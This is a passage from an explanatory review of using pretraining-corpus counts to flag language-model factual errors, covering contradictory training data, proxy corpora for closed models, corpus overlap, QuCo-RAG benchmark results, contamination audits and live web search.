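*Taken out of context* (2023) found a similar effect with two invented news sources that contradicted each other about chatbots. After fine-tuning, the model gave the answer from the source whose claims had more often matched the chatbots' behaviour elsewhere in the training data.

These are fine-tuning experiments on invented facts, so they may not describe ordinary pretraining well. Still, they suggest that a count giving a newspaper article and a forum post equal weight won't always predict the model's answer.

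### Does the model's confidence reflect the conflict?

If models became uncertain whenever their training data disagreed, there would be little need to measure the disagreement in the corpus. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) tested whether models do this by continuing the pretraining of four models on short biographies of 2,000 invented people. For 1,000 of these people, two biographies disagreed about one fact, such as the person's university. The researchers also trained a second copy of each model without the contradictory versions.

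They then read off the network's prediction after each layer. In GPT-2 XL, the entropy of this prediction fell in both copies until layer 40, close to the end of the network. After that, it kept falling towards 0 in the copy without contradictions and rose towards 1 in the copy with them. The other three models, which had 1 to 4 billion parameters, behaved similarly. So a model seems to become less confident when its training data are evenly split between conflicting claims.

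However, a model's uncertainty doesn't show what caused it. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) proposes semantic entropy as a measure of conflicting knowledge, but notes that a lack of information can make a model's answers vary in the same way. A corpus search could distinguish these causes. If the search finds no text on the question, the model is probably guessing. If it finds two well-supported answers, the model has probably learned both.

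A model may also be confident despite a conflict in its training data if one side dominates. Some evidence for this comes from prompts with contradictory documents, though these aren't the same as contradictory training data. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) reports that, on biomedical questions, four models became more certain when researchers added a correct document to a prompt that contained an incorrect one. Their certainty often depended on which document they followed rather than on whether the documents disagreed.

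Both methods do worst when nearly all the relevant documents state a falsehood, as with the 1,180 documents against 20 in the table. The entropy of the corpus is then close to zero, and a model that follows the majority will confidently give the wrong answer.

### No direct test so far

No published study seems to have tested whether disagreement in a pretraining corpus predicts a model's errors. Experiments on contradictory documents measure what models learn, but none uses the contradictions to flag answers. Ravichander and colleagues recorded whether the right and wrong facts were in the training data, but did not compare how much support each had.

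The closest tool is *ConflictScore* (2026), which compares each claim in an answer with each retrieved document. A similar comparison could supply the counts for a corpus, but *ConflictScore* has so far treated every document as equally reliable, so a conspiracy site counts as much as a reference work. Its developers tried having a model judge how trustworthy the documents were before it rewrote its answers. On TruthfulQA, this raised the score of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, only from 85.03 to 85.19.

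## Can the check be used on models whose training data are secret?

Most people use models whose developers don't publish the training text. Outsiders can still check a model's answers against a proxy corpus, an open corpus that stands in for the secret one. The argument for this is that developers collect text from much the same places. Min and colleagues name Common Crawl (the public archive of web pages), Wikipedia and books as the common sources. If so, two names that never appear together in one large corpus should rarely appear together in another.

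### How much do web corpora overlap?

The overlap between corpora is small when measured document by document. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, compared ten corpora and counted two documents as the same only if their text was identical. The largest group of documents common to three corpora had 1.68 million members, less than 1% of any of the three. Nearly all of C4's documents should also be in mC4-en, a larger corpus from the same archive, where they would make up about 9% of the total. The measured share was only 0.04%. The researchers suspect that the two projects formatted the same pages differently.

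Comparing web addresses avoids the formatting problem. *FinGPT* (2023) reports that 65% of the pages in one Finnish collection from Common Crawl were also in a second, larger one, but only 29% of the pages in the second were in the first. The extracted text differed even for pages in both. In a sample of 100,000 such pages, 73% of the 5-grams in one version were in the other, and 84% the other way round.

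Developers also filter Common Crawl by different standards. The OLMo 2 corpus consists mostly of DCLM-baseline, whose filter *SmolLM2* (2025) describes as a classifier trained partly on popular posts from a forum for simple explanations. The DCLM filter favours a conversational style, while FineWeb-Edu favours educational text. In Arabic, too, overlap depends heavily on which corpora are compared. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) reports that C4 shares 9.16 billion tokens with CulturaX and 0.66 billion with FineWeb-2, both of which are Common Crawl corpora. Specialised text overlaps least. According to *RefinedGAW* (2026), roughly nine in ten documents from a crawl of German academic websites had no match in the general German corpora used for comparison.

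Shared facts matter more than shared pages for a lookup, and the evidence for shared facts is better. For each TriviaQA question, Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents in five corpora that contain both the question's subject and its correct answer. They then ranked the questions by count in each corpus and compared the rankings. The rank correlations ran from 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 would mean the same order, and Wikipedia differed most from the rest. The researchers concluded that adding more varied sources would do little to improve a model's knowledge, since the sources largely cover the same facts.

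But the comparison left out questions with a count of zero and covered mostly common facts. The same facts can be common in two corpora even if different pairs of names are missing from each. *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026) has a similar limit. It estimates the contents of hidden corpora from tokenizer vocabularies, and swapping one proxy web corpus for another reduced the error from about 5% to 4%. This supports using a proxy to estimate token frequencies, but tokens are far more common than pairs of names.

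A simple model shows where a proxy is likely to fail. Suppose k pages in the secret corpus contain a pair of names, and each page has an independent chance s of being in the proxy as well. The chance that the proxy has none of them is (1 − s)ᵏ. With the two Finnish figures as values of s, this gives:

| Pages with both names in the secret corpus | Proxy has none, s = 29% | Proxy has none, s = 65% |
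|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 35% |
| 5 | 18% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 0.1% | practically 0 |

A false zero is less likely than this if the proxy has other pages with the pair, but more likely because pages from one website tend to be included or excluded together. Either way, false zeros should be concentrated among facts that few pages state.

### Results on four other models

Min and colleagues tested the argument by running QuCo-RAG on four models from other developers, using the 4-trillion-token OLMo 2 corpus as the proxy. The table gives QuCo-RAG's EM scores and its lead over the best competing method. F1 gives partial credit for words the answer shares with the reference.

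| Model | Questions | No retrieval | Best other method | QuCo-RAG | EM lead | F1 lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2WikiMultihopQA | 26.4 | 35.9 | 50.0 | 14.1 | 13.6 |
| | HotpotQA | 21.6 | 38.6 | 41.6 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2WikiMultihopQA | 29.5 | 33.5 | 38.4 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| | HotpotQA | 20.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2WikiMultihopQA | 54.7 | 60.0 | 64.6 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
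| | HotpotQA | 40.1 | 40.1 | 48.2 | 8.1 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5-chat | 2WikiMultihopQA | 50.1 | 51.0 | 59.7 | 8.7 | 3.2 |
| | HotpotQA | 37.7 | 42.9 | 48.4 | 5.5 | 4.0 |

QuCo-RAG came first in all eight settings. Its average EM lead was 6.5 points, compared with 8.4 on the OLMo 2 models, whose own corpus it could search. Using a proxy corpus may have lowered accuracy a little, or the gap may come from differences between the models. Min and colleagues don't report running an OLMo 2 model with a corpus other than its own, which would separate the two explanations. The smallest leads, about 3 points on 1,000 questions, could be due in good part to chance.

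For the GPT models on 2WikiMultihopQA, the F1 leads are much smaller than the EM leads, so some of the improvement there probably comes from matching the reference's wording rather than from getting more answers right.

These results also provide little evidence about whether corpus counts beat model uncertainty on closed models. DRAGIN, ETC and SeaKR need data from inside the model that OpenAI's interface doesn't supply. FLARE was the only uncertainty-based method tested on GPT-4.1, where it scored below no retrieval on both question sets, and none was tested on GPT-5-chat. The results do show that the corpus check has a practical advantage, since it needs only the text of the model's answer.

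Newer models have since replaced all four, and there seems to be no later test of the method on closed models. The check would be less precise on better models, because they make fewer errors. With the detection rate of 50% and false-alarm rate of 5% assumed earlier, its precision would be 53% on a model that is wrong 10% of the time. If gaps in the proxy doubled the false-alarm rate, precision would fall to 36%.

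### Evidence about the claim or about the model?

Min and colleagues take the transfer results as support for the idea that large corpora overlap so much that one can represent another. A different explanation fits the results equally well. A count over trillions of tokens measures whether people have written about two names together, which is evidence about a claim no matter who makes it. If so, the check would also work on a sentence by a student, or by a model with quite different training data. The sentences that Fan and colleagues checked by hand support this explanation, since counts from Wikipedia alone were enough to tell likely errors from likely truths.

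The two explanations lead to different conclusions when the proxy and the secret corpus disagree. Suppose the proxy has six pages that credit Ilse Marrant with the music of the invented opera *The Glass Ferry*, and the secret corpus has none. If the model guesses "Marrant", the lookup passes a correct answer for which the model had no evidence. Now suppose the secret corpus has a scanned theatre programme with her name and the proxy has nothing. The lookup flags a correct answer that the model learned from a good source. A user who only wants to know whether to trust the answer is helped in the first case and misled in the second, while a researcher who wants to know what the model read is misled in both.

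A result from Zhong and colleagues suggests that the second case may be common for obscure facts. They found almost no matches for rarely cited papers in the open indexes. Yet after a multiple-choice test, they concluded that when models failed to name who wrote little-known papers, the main cause was trouble retrieving the names, not a lack of knowledge. If so, many of these papers were in the models' training data, even if they are missing from the open indexes. The evidence is indirect, because multiple-choice questions can give clues to the answer and the index counts were unreliable.

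### What the exact corpus would add

Explaining an error requires the exact corpus. If a model names Jon Petrak, the librettist, as the opera's composer, a stand-in corpus can show that many web pages mention him with the opera, but not whether the model was trained on those pages or on one with the same mistake. Ravichander and colleagues faced this problem when they traced errors by Llama and GPT models in stand-in corpora, since an error with no source in the stand-in may still have one in the real data. Kandpal and colleagues also used a stand-in for GPT-3, scaling up the counts from the 39-gigabyte OpenWebText. They put those results in an appendix because they were unsure of the model's size, its training data and whether it had been trained further.

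Audits of training data need the exact corpus even more, because they check for particular documents. One common audit searches the training data for test questions, since a model trained on them will score too well. Elazar and colleagues counted a test question as present if all its input texts appeared in a single document. By this measure, RedPajama contained every question in the test set of COPA, which asks for the cause or effect of an event, while C4, OSCAR and the Pile each contained at most 1.2%. For RTE, which tests whether one text implies another, RedPajama contained 67% of the questions and the other three no more than 0.2%.

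*Dolma* (2024) reports that over 90% of the test set of SNLI, another collection of sentence pairs, appears in Dolma. Elazar and colleagues found at most 1.2% of it in any of their four corpora. Someone who searched one of these corpora in place of another could therefore have concluded that a test was absent from the training data when nearly all of it was there. The high correlations between counts of trivia facts don't show that two corpora contain the same tests, because the web repeats a well-known fact on thousands of pages but may have only a few copies of a particular test file.

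### What a live web search would add

If the check measures whether people have written about a claim, there is no special reason to use an old corpus. A live search covers recent events and pages that the filters removed, and it returns sources that a person can read. It can also find pages that use another form of a name.

Web search gives poor counts, though. When Zhong and colleagues searched Google for papers by title and authors, a paper with no citations, "Is this tragic or comic" by H. White, returned 49.3 million results. The title is short and made of common words, so it matched unrelated pages. The researchers had to discard the fifth of papers with the highest counts in each citation group before comparing the groups. Live results also change from day to day, so nobody can repeat a check exactly. They can include pages that copied the error from a chatbot.

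Min and colleagues also let the GPT models use OpenAI's built-in web search. On HotpotQA, EM fell from 40.1 to 8.9 for GPT-4.1 and from 37.7 to 19.8 for GPT-5-chat. They blame noisy search results and a search tool that isn't built for complicated questions. That may be part of the reason, but search may also have lowered EM by encouraging longer or differently worded answers. On 2WikiMultihopQA, GPT-5-chat's F1 rose from 67.0 to 69.8 with search, while its EM fell from 50.1 to 48.3. The models used search to write their answers, so these results don't test a system that first writes an answer and then searches for evidence on each claim.

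### What a pretraining index leaves out

Min and colleagues acknowledge that a corpus from 2024 can't be used to verify a sports result from 2025 or a claim about an organisation founded after 2024, and they propose updating the index regularly. But coverage of events is incomplete well before the index's final date, because people keep writing about an event for years. Most of Dolma's documents date from 2020 to 2022, according to the paper that introduced it. With an old index, the check also passes outdated answers, such as the name of a company's former chief executive.

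A proxy therefore gets worse with each new generation of models unless somebody updates it. The tests above couldn't detect this because both question sets date from 2020 or earlier. Infini-gram mini has indexed web snapshots from 2025, but using it to search for two names at once is impractical.

Some proxies leave out text deliberately. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes a home-made proxy of about 600 billion tokens from 14 sources, including scientific papers, Reddit, fiction and news. The researchers kept only text from December 2022 or earlier wherever possible. Such a limit excludes most chatbot writing, which is useful when checking a chatbot's claims, but it also excludes everything else written since.

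Books are another gap. The longest document Elazar and colleagues found in both the Pile and RedPajama was a 28-million-token social science encyclopedia from a collection called Books3. A reference work like that can link thousands of names that few web pages mention together. The OLMo 2 corpus is mostly web pages, so a fact found mainly in books may well have a count of zero there. If the publisher of an open corpus withdraws its books over copyright, any later index will lack them, but models trained on the earlier version will keep what they learned.

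After pretraining, developers train a model further on example answers and on ratings of its replies, some of them written by other models. Olmo 3 gets little text from these stages, and the Allen Institute publishes that text, but for a closed model, outsiders usually don't know how much there is or what it contains. A model could learn a false claim from another model's mistake, and no search of the web would find the source. Min and colleagues point out that later training also often encourages decisive answers, which can make a model more confident when it is wrong.

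Finally, many systems now search while they answer. A model may correctly report this morning's news from a page it has just opened, even though the names in its sentence appear only separately in the pretraining data. The claim therefore has to be compared with the retrieved page as well. That comparison has to check more than whether the names appear together, because a page that names both opponents in a match would count equally as support for "Petrak beat Wendelin" and "Wendelin beat Petrak".
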